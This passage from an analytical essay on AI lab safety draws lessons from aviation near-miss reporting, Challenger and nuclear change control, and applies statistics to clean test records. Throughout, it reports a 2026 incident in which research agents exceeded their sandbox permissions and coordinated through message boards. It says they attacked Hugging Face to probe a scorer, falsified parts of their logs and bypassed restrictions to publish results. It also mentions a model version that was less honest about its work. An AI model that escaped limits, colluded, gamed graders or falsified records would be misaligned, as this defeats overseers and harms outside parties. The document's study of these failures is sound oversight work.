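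Laboratories also need to measure how realistic their rebuilt tasks are. Li and colleagues found that replacing up to nine of the latest messages in a conversation did not remove traces of the model that originally wrote it. They recommend using material from the same family of models where possible. If a model can still distinguish rebuilt tasks from real ones with an AUROC of, say, 0.85, the laboratory has not solved the problem. A score near 0.5 would be reassuring, provided the model is not concealing its ability.

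The more direct check is to compare expected and observed rates of misbehaviour after release. Before launch, the laboratory records how often it expects each kind of misbehaviour. Afterwards, it applies the same monitor and definitions to real use, with privacy protections. People also examine a random sample by hand, since a monitor built on a similar model may share its blind spots. If the tests predicted 1 case in 1,000 tasks and staff find 5 in 1,000, the cause could be evaluation awareness or a different mix of tasks. Staff can tell these apart by comparing similar tasks and by looking for internal signs that the model recognised the tests. The comparison provides almost no information about behaviour so rare that neither the tests nor the sample contains a case.

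## Reporting near misses and learning from them

Monitoring helps only if the people who notice something odd can tell someone who will act on it. In late May 2026, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. More than six weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. In between, the leaders who dealt with a related failure did not know about the messages. Aviation had a similar problem in the 1970s, and its solution is the one people most often recommend to AI companies.

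### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Washington's Dulles airport in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

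The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report anything that worried them, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because few pilots would report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. "Confidential" describes the system more accurately than "anonymous", the term Barkett and colleagues use, because the analysts need to know who filed a report in order to ask about it.

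People who report also get some protection. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the fine or suspension. This "no-blame" protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It is independent of both the FAA and the industry, and Barkett and colleagues note that it publishes its findings in full. US law keeps the board's conclusions about causes out of lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence, so witnesses have less reason to be as guarded with a safety investigator as they would be with an opposing lawyer.

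This arrangement works only when people recognise that something went wrong and the causes are similar enough to recur. The United crew knew they had nearly hit a mountain, and the next crew had the same chart and the same kind of clearance.

### Recognising an error

Schulman (2021), a political scientist who studies high reliability organisations, argues that their staff can easily tell what counts as an error. They know what each action should achieve and can see whether it did. He attributes this to mature technology and long experience of the same tasks. Electricity grid dispatchers, for example, know which controls change the grid's state and what each one does. People inside and outside the organisation also agree on which events must never happen, such as a collision between two airliners, because they dread the consequences.

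Staff in these organisations also watch for conditions that make errors more likely, which Schulman calls precursors. These can be physical, such as a high temperature or a lost sensor, or organisational, such as a noisy control room or two departments that no longer trust each other. Operators who cannot tell whether conditions are safe treat their uncertainty as a precursor too. An air traffic controller who reports being in "unstudied conditions" can close a sector of airspace, even if nobody has made a mistake.

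Schulman warns against applying this account elsewhere, and he specifically excludes organisations that develop new technology. People judge a research organisation by its eventual success, however many failures came first, whereas a single new failure can undo a high reliability organisation's success. Frontier laboratories are research organisations by this standard. An agent that finds an unexpected route to an answer may have made a discovery or broken into a system. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it sometimes wants agents to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to draw the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable ones in training.

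Still, laboratories can identify some errors easily. If an agent reaches the internet during a task that is supposed to run offline, it has crossed a set limit, and laboratory staff can recognise this without a theory of deep learning. A laboratory can therefore define many errors as crossing such limits, without first deciding whether the agent's solution was clever or improper.

Schulman also thinks that managers of hazardous systems should worry less about "unknown unknowns" than about "unknown knowns", which are facts that somebody in the organisation knows but the people who need them do not. He sees unknown knowns as a cause of the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The Hugging Face incident involved both unknown unknowns and unknown knowns.

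### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, but it kept trying. It attempted to get out through Artifactory, a server that supplies agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

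Four days later, an agent that needed a different missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but they could now leave each other messages. They did this without exploiting a security flaw, using login details that OpenAI had given them for downloading software.

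By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload found six Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords, publicly exposed online and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July breach, but that breach involved the same target and type of credential. Around 26 May, an internal team also saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

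On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, gained administrator control of the package server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

Heavy traffic from the agents made the server unavailable late on 4 July. Staff opened a security incident the next day and discovered the takeover. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' login details and reported the flaw to the server's developer, JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The rebuild had wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know it had existed.

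### The breach and its discovery

By 8 July, agents had regained internet access through a different flaw, and they set up a new message board the same day. On 10 July, one of them posted 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its users' datasets. They also obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

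The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had used the new board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, but without the safeguards that customers get.

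Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but predicted that the scoring program would check their method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

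Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical", and describes others that argued against particular tactics or acted to stop the transfer of private data. It gives no example of an agent that alerted staff.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking OpenAI's own internal systems, and on 19 July the company began investigating after an alert about unusual activity on the package server. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so. Both companies had been investigating the same attack.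 OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

The table shows how long each stage of the incident took to come to light, counted in days from the event.

| Event | Date | OpenAI staff noticed | The public learnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents begin leaving messages for one another | 12 May | Around 26 May (14 days) | 5 August (85 days) |
| Agents take control of the package server | 26 June | Alert on 27 June (1 day); takeover found on 5 July (9 days) | By 26 August (61 days) |
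| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | The breach on 16 July (5 days); OpenAI's role on 21 July (10 days) |

OpenAI's security tool detected the June takeover's effects within a day, two weeks before the breach. The responders mainly needed to better understand what they had found. The public waited longest to hear about the events that had done no visible harm outside OpenAI, although another laboratory could have learnt most from those while there was still time.

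### What OpenAI found and changed

OpenAI traced part of the problem to its tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (about 22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which would affect at least 269 tasks. If they are right, OpenAI's models had received credit for about 70 or more of those tasks, presumably by unintended routes that the scorer did not check.

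Training was also partly responsible. OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. Serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had also become more common. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which made it more likely to happen again.

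An important difference from aviation is that an unreported near miss during training can change the model itself, whereas an aircraft is as safe after an unreported near miss as it was before. The research model was in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were open, and agents running on this model set up the new board in July.

OpenAI also admits organisational failures. It had not applied its customers' safeguards to these evaluations, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have caught the agents more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be generous, because the company improved the monitoring methods in its review after learning what to look for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed or failed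 to act on several warnings.

OpenAI has not explained why the May observation went no further. METR could not find out, because OpenAI's terms excluded OpenAI's response from the outside investigation and limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, which matches the records that METR mostly used. The evidence about the organisational causes therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself.

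OpenAI said in August that it was drawing up rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in training and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also isolating its test systems more thoroughly, training models to stop when a task is impossible, and teaching them to distrust instructions from other agents. It paused some training while it began this work.

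One change gives responders 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, if it is among the most severe. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which reverses the decision of 27 June. Staff who do not understand what they are seeing now have a reason to stop, much like Schulman's controllers.

### Ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar causes

The following table sorts the causes that OpenAI and METR found by whether an older industry would know how to deal with them. The sorting is an interpretation of their findings, and neither organisation does it itself.

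| Cause | Would HRO practice address it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders of the July response did not know what staff had seen in May and June. | Yes | One place to send reports, and a named person who reads them |
| On-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. | Yes | A rule to stop when nobody can explain an alert |
| Evaluations resumed two days after staff found the takeover. | Yes | Approval to restart from someone outside the team |
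| The monitors were not running. | Yes | A checklist before every run |
| Many agents shared the same login details. | Yes | Separate, limited permissions for each agent |
| Some tasks were impossible. | Partly | Better checks of the tasks, and training that rewards an agent for giving up |
| Training rewarded prohibited behaviour. | No | Measurement of such behaviour throughout training |
| Agents accepted goals and permissions from one another. | No | Tests with groups of agents, including ones that give bad instructions |
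| Agents found unknown flaws, and a new route within two days of the rebuild. | Only partly | Removal of the connection, since repairs cover only known routes |
| Agents falsified parts of their own records. | Only partly | Logs that agents cannot alter |

Half of these causes are ordinary mistakes. Correcting any of the first four might have prevented the breach or cut it short, so defenders of HRO practice can fairly cite this incident in its favour. But even with better reporting, OpenAI would still have had a model that had learnt to look for ways out, and would still have needed to find out why.

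Aviation's habit of fixing the specific cause of an accident can mislead AI laboratories. After Flight 514, clearer rules for descending made the same misunderstanding less likely. On 6 July, OpenAI blocked the flaw its agents had used, but they found another. The circumstances were the same both times: persistent agents, impossible tasks and a shared server. A laboratory that classifies near misses only by technical flaw would probably file the June and July events separately.

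No-blame reporting might not have helped much either. Nobody has shown that the team that saw the board in May kept quiet because they feared punishment. They may not have known how to classify what they saw or whom to tell. A laboratory should protect people who report, but it also has to tell them what to report and where.

### *Challenger* and the normalisation of deviance

An organisation can also receive every report but gradually stop being alarmed by them. Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, an idea she developed from her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

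Each of the shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings, something the design did not allow for. The shuttle had landed safely, so they studied the damage, decided that there was enough safety margin and kept flying. As more shuttles landed safely with damaged rings, engineers came to expect the damage, even though it was a sign that the design was wrong.

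On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued against launching *Challenger* in the freezing weather forecast for the next morning. Their managers and NASA overruled them. Barkett and colleagues point out that delays had reversed the burden of proof, so the engineers had to show that a launch would be unsafe, whereas previously someone would have had to show that it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

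The engineers had struggled to prove their case partly because of how people had used the data. Looking only at flights with damaged rings, they could see no clear link to temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster added the flights without damage. Rings had suffered on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

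(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.0033,

or about 1 in 300. A file of near misses would not have contained this evidence, because the uneventful flights were not in it.

According to Vaughan, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely thought it was safe. This makes normalisation hard to prevent by hiring better people or punishing bad ones.

### Four mechanisms in AI development

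Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in the research on such failures and argue that all four operate at frontier laboratories.

- Production pressure. Companies and countries are racing one another, so any safety test that might delay a release is a cost. People who urge caution have to justify it, as the Thiokol engineers did.
- False assurance from past success. A model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, and the company takes this as evidence for both the model and the tests. It then becomes harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model.
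- Structural secrecy. Information gets stuck because safety researchers, product teams and executives work separately and report to different people. Nobody has to hide anything.
- Erosion of independent oversight. Laboratories write their own safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which Boeing's employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf.

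The Hugging Face incident fits structural secrecy well, since the information existed but did not reach the people who needed it. It might also fit normalisation. Agents that cheat on tests are a familiar problem at every laboratory, so staff may have taken the message board for one more example. However, OpenAI has published nothing that confirms this, and a single decision by on-call staff is not the gradual drift that normalisation describes.

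Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is inconclusive. That safety researchers have left and companies have revised their safety policies is consistent with normalisation, but also with "organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly after disasters, so the cases cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. They also concede that AI researchers discuss these dangers far more openly than people at NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

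They propose checking whether a company is learning or normalising risk by looking at what prompts it to change its policies. A company that is learning should change them in response to new safety information, rather than in response to competitors' actions. OpenAI's new rules followed new safety information, which favours learning, but almost any company would tighten its rules after a public embarrassment. A harder test will come when the 30-minute rule has produced a year of false alarms and a rival is about to release a better model. An auditor should ask for every revision of such a rule, with its date and the reason for it.

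### Logs that do not depend on the agents

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) relies on people volunteering information, and an AI laboratory cannot expect this of its agents. Pilots have reason to report because doing so can protect their careers and help prevent a crash that might kill them, but AI agents have neither incentive. A laboratory can train agents to report problems and should give them a way to do so, but it also has to record their actions automatically.

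Agents must not be able to alter these records. METR found clear signs that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the examples it found were small experiments, and it warns that better falsification would have been harder to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI keeps more than one kind of log. An auditor should ask which log investigators rely on and whether any agent could have changed it.

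Automatic logging also records uneventful runs, the kind of case that was missing from the *Challenger* engineers' analysis. Voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it. With complete logs, a laboratory can compare the rate of attempted escapes on impossible tasks with the rate on solvable ones, or the rates before and after a change to training.

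### What counts as an AI near miss

The usual definition of a near miss depends on what could have happened, which is hard to judge when nobody knows what an agent would have done next. A more practical definition would cover any event in which an agent crosses, or tries to cross, a limit on what it may access, change or communicate, and no serious harm follows. It should also cover human mistakes, such as running an evaluation with a monitor switched off.

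Under this definition, staff would have had to report the failed attempt of 8 May, the first note of 12 May, the internet access of 26 May and the takeover of 26 June. The definition needs the word "communicate" because agents set up the first message board with login details they were allowed to use, which a definition based on security breaches would have missed. OpenAI's planned triggers for escalation similarly include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round technical limits.

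Some events will not fit any definition of a near miss. Schulman's account of uncertainty suggests adding a category for behaviour that staff cannot explain, which they could report without first deciding whether it was an error. Someone else at the laboratory may recognise the behaviour, or it may make sense after a second example.

### Too many reports to read

A broad definition of a near miss will produce more reports than people can examine. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Reading 1 million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would take 50 hours at 250 words a minute, so one person would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The investigators had six days on site, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits.

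The investigators were not happy with the result. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously. The investigators were also using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it was misleading them.

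A laboratory can reduce these problems by sorting events according to the limit crossed. A person should be told immediately about contact with an outside company's systems, the same day about a breach of an internal limit, and in a weekly batch about failed attempts. Staff should group events that share a cause, so that 500 agents stuck on the same impossible task produce one investigation instead of 500. The laboratory should sort events with a different model from the one that produced them, and test the sorting model with staged incidents, as it would test human reviewers.

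Staff also need to check what the sorting model discards. Suppose it discards 100,000 events and staff read a random 300 without finding a serious one. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the discarded events are serious, but 1% would still be 1,000 events. The sample can reveal that the model is working very badly, but it cannot guarantee that the model discarded nothing important.

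Large totals also need a clear unit. METR uses "tens of thousands" for the agents that OpenAI launched from 8 July, most of which never used the message board. The same episode could count as about 1,200 agents breaking a rule on communication, about 700 agents attacking a company, or one incident. Readers need to know which unit a figure uses before they can compare laboratories or interpret a headline about thousands of AI incidents.

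### Sharing reports between companies

United's warning in 1974 did not help TWA because it stayed inside United. AI companies have a similar problem. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, so a laboratory that promptly described the first one could have helped the others look for theirs. OpenAI did report the package server flaw to JFrog within a day of finding the takeover, but software companies have long had a routine for disclosing such flaws. There is no comparable routine for disclosing a pattern of behaviour in a model.

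A useful shared report could be short. It would describe the task, the limit the agent crossed, how staff found out and how long it took them to find out, and what they changed. It would leave out the technical steps, which could help attackers, and the training details that companies regard as trade secrets. OpenAI withheld some details of this kind from METR's published report, but METR judged that the redactions hid almost nothing important to its conclusions.

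Companies have reasons to keep quiet about near misses, since a report could help a competitor, a regulator or somebody suing for damages. METR's investigators admit that while drafting their report they considered that a harsh one might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions. Aviation dealt with the fear of reporting by having NASA collect the reports, removing names and limiting what courts could use. An AI version would need a similarly trusted recipient and probably legal protection too. It should also keep aviation's exceptions, so that a company could not escape responsibility for a break-in by filing a report about it.

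## Renewing the safety evidence each time the model changes

A near-miss report describes how one model behaved, and the laboratory may have replaced that model before another company reads the report. Older industries have less trouble with this because they run nearly the same equipment for decades. Before they change something, they work out which of their old evidence will still apply, a process engineers call change control.

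### How a nuclear plant approves a change

The operator of a US nuclear plant keeps a safety analysis report, a long document that lists the accidents the plant has to withstand and shows by calculation that it would withstand them. Before engineers replace a pump or rewrite a procedure, they have to compare the change with this report. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, gives them eight questions, which amount to the following:

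- Would the change cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident in the report, or in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions?
- Would it more than minimally worsen the consequences of such an accident or malfunction?
- Could it lead to a type of accident that the report does not cover, or to a malfunction with a different result?
- Would it exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel?
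- Does the case for the change rest on a different method of calculation from the report's?

If every answer is no, the operator may make the change on its own authority. Otherwise, it first has to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to amend its licence. The operator also has to keep its written evaluations and send the regulator a summary of its changes at least every two years.

The eight questions rely on engineers' predictions about a change, so the procedure can fail when those predictions are wrong. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant around 2010 and concluded under this rule that it could install the new design without prior approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year in service, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. The designers' computer model had underestimated how fast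 steam would flow past the tubes. Nobody was hurt, but the company closed the plant for good in 2013.

An AI laboratory can borrow the procedure for small changes. Giving an agent a new tool, letting it run longer or loosening a monitor's settings can each change the risk, and staff can ask similar questions about all of them. Every new model should get a full review, because nobody can confidently rule out a kind of failure that the old analysis does not cover.

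Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under EU rules, to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The company must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to the company's released models, but only in some cases to models it uses internally.

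### What a clean record proves

The 3/n rule for clean records works only if the operations are independent and representative of later use. The table applies the rule at 95% confidence to the air traffic controllers' five-year record and to some possible test programmes for an AI agent.

| Clean record | Ceiling on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 375 million aircraft handlings | 8 in a billion | 0.008 |
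| 3 million test runs | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 100,000 test runs | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 test runs | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

If customers start a million runs a day, a laboratory that has run 1,000 tests without a failure cannot rule out 3,000 failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

We can also estimate how likely a clean test record is to continue. An analyst with no prior view might treat every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m are also clean is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For 1,000 clean tests and a million real runs on the first day, this is about 1 in 1,000, so the analyst should expect at least one failure that day. Most people would start with a more hopeful view of a carefully trained model, which may be reasonable, but they need reasons for it other than the 1,000 tests.

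Aviation has the same difficulty with software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems on airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, one machine would have to run without failing for about 340,000 years to show this. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that nobody can demonstrate such a low rate for complex software before it enters service.

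Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as software improves, because the common faults turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini compared a command and control system after 40 failures in testing and after 130. Total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold between the two points, but the average time to the next failure had grown slightly less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

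A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini think that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure. This problem is even greater for AI because retraining adjusts weights that the model uses for many other purposes, whereas a programmer can often confine a repair to a few lines of code. A laboratory that finds one failure in 1,000 runs and trains it away has a new model with no operating record yet.

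### Why AI test runs count for less

Test runs are often less independent than they look. A laboratory might get its 1,000 runs by giving an agent 50 tasks 20 times each. If the agent either always fails a particular task or never does, the repeats add no information. The effective sample size is then 50, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises to about 6%, or 60,000 failures a day at a million runs a day.

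The tests are also unlikely to be representative. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability result from one environment to another. Customers will give a general-purpose model tasks that its testers never considered, and the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that the possible inputs to such a model are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish that it is safe in general.

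Laboratories can at least run tests cheaply and in huge numbers. Returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but added that people then have to worry more about whether the test equipment works and judges the results correctly. ExploitGym's scorer, for example, apparently credited OpenAI's models with solving tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. If a scorer detects only 1 failure in 10, then 1,000 runs with no recorded failures support a ceiling of 3% on the failure rate, rather than the usual 0.3%. If it can never detect a particular kind of failure, more runs will provide no evidence about that kind, however many there are.

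### How quickly the evidence ages

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. The count covers the whole industry, so no single laboratory replaced its model that often. But individual companies also move fast. Within a month of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had a successor ready for safety tests and had cancelled the successor's release.

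Newer models can also do longer tasks. METR measures this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the time horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that pace it grows by about a third in seven weeks, nearly triples in six months and grows eightfold in a year. OpenAI reviews its safety report every six months, so by the next review the report could describe a model with about a third of the current model's time horizon, unless a change in the model has triggered an earlier revision.

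OpenAI's ratings of its models' ability to attack computer systems rose quickly too. In February 2026, its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated a newly launched model as "High" for the first time, as a precaution. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached "Critical", the next level up. It confirmed this rating on 1 September, about seven months after the first "High". The interval is a rough guide to the pace because the earlier rating was precautionary, but it leaves little time to design, build and test new safeguards.

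### What carries over to the next model

Good behaviour does not reliably carry over from one version of a model to the next, so each version has to be tested. OpenAI had reported that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than the model before it, but the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, reversed some of this progress. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than Astra about what it had and had not done. She said it also went ahead without permission more often and sometimes used outside services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI noticed these problems because it tested for them again in the new version.

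Other evidence keeps some of its value, especially evidence about people and equipment.

| What the laboratory already has | What it can keep | What it has to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Most of the control structure, if roles, tools and permissions are the same | Ask what a more capable model could do with each permission |
| Tests based on past incidents | The tests, unless the new model saw them in training | Run all of them and add harder ones |
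| Isolated network | The equipment and settings | Attack the network with the new model |
| Monitors | The software and the response rota | Measure missed incidents and false alarms on the new model |
| Evidence that the old model could not do something dangerous | Very little | Test for the ability from scratch |
| Clean record in use | Some reassurance if the change was small | Start a new count |

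A laboratory could count the previous model's record as partial evidence about the new one. Suppose the previous model completed a million runs without a serious failure. If staff count each as 1% of a run by the new model, they begin with 10,000 clean runs and a ceiling of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of serious failures. If they count each as 0.01%, they begin with 100 clean runs and a ceiling of 3 in 100. The result depends almost entirely on the percentage, and nobody knows the right one. A laboratory could estimate it roughly by checking how well each model's failure rates have predicted those of the next, although it will have few past cases and should give heavy weight to any in which the newer model did much worse than predicted.

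### The argument over limited release

If tests cannot reveal everything, a company can release a model to a few people, watch closely and widen access gradually. This is a careful form of iterative deployment, the approach David Robinson criticised when he left OpenAI. Real users give the model representative tasks, and a popular product can complete more runs in a day than a test team can in months.

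OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides a good example of the benefits of renewing safety evidence. The company let some staff use a model that could work on a problem for very long periods, and the model behaved in ways that existing tests had missed. In one case, it was told to share its results only inside the company, but it spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions and published the results. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions. In another case, each of the model's steps could look acceptable even though the whole sequence was not.

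OpenAI withdrew access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish. When staff replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. The company then gave staff limited access again and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

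This is good evidence that limited use can expose faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the repaired system is safe, because OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying the same incidents that it had designed them to address. OpenAI also did not apply the lesson across the whole company. In July, agents in a separate evaluation attacked Hugging Face while the monitors that read agents' reasoning were switched off.

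Limited release can also have irreversible effects. OpenAI quickly took down the results its model had published, but other people had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries in a public competition built on it. No harm followed, because the method was only a better way to train a small language model. A stolen database or the model's own weights would be just as hard to retrieve.

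A company can use the 3/n rule to estimate the risk each time it expands access. If one stage has no failures and the next has ten times as many runs, the next could have up to about 30 failures. With twice as many runs, it could have up to about 6. Smaller steps reduce this number but do not bring it close to zero. A company can accept 30 failures if each one deletes a file that it can restore from a backup, but not even one that causes irreversible harm on a large scale.

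Supporters and critics of iterative deployment therefore disagree mostly about which failures to expect. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that Robinson asks readers to imagine autonomous agents that operate like ransomware gangs and lock hospitals' computer systems. Gradual release is a sensible way to learn if early failures are small and resemble later ones, as they do on an aircraft carrier. But many weeks of limited use without incident would provide little warning if a model could behave well until it had the opportunity to do serious damage. Before each expansion, a laboratory should at least write down the worst thing the model could do with its new access and whether anyone could reverse it.

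### Capability thresholds and tests during training

Companies also try to decide in advance when a model needs stronger safeguards. One way is to set a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, at which the company promises to take particular precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of 12 companies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specified when to run evaluations, and eight included conditions for halting development. Some of these policies, including Anthropic's, have since changed.

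Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A "Critical" model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. This makes sense because agents can do damage from inside a laboratory, as the Hugging Face incident showed. But OpenAI can only measure an ability once some version of the model has it. When the company decided in August that Astra might be Critical, staff were already using it for research. OpenAI had to stop many tasks until it could move them to more secure systems.

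A laboratory can reduce the delay by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that it saves during training, and by introducing safeguards before the model reaches the threshold. If an ability doubles every four months and staff test for it every two, it can grow by about 41% between tests, so they would have to introduce the safeguards at roughly 70% of the threshold. This margin assumes steady growth, but abilities sometimes appear abruptly. A model can also become more capable after training, when someone gives it better tools or more time to think.

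Thresholds have other weaknesses. Many depend on phrases such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance", so the people who apply them have to use judgement under commercial pressure. To its credit, OpenAI tightened controls on GPT-6.1 Astra when it suspected a Critical rating but had not yet confirmed it. A model might also perform below its real ability in a test. And OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concentrates on a few abilities that could cause severe harm. Astra's reported problems were dishonesty and acting without permission, so a laboratory needs thresholds for behaviour as well as for ability.

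In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that every company should have to prove its safeguards adequate before its models pass agreed levels of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want to base the levels on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

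where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and staff can calculate it cheaply for any checkpoint.

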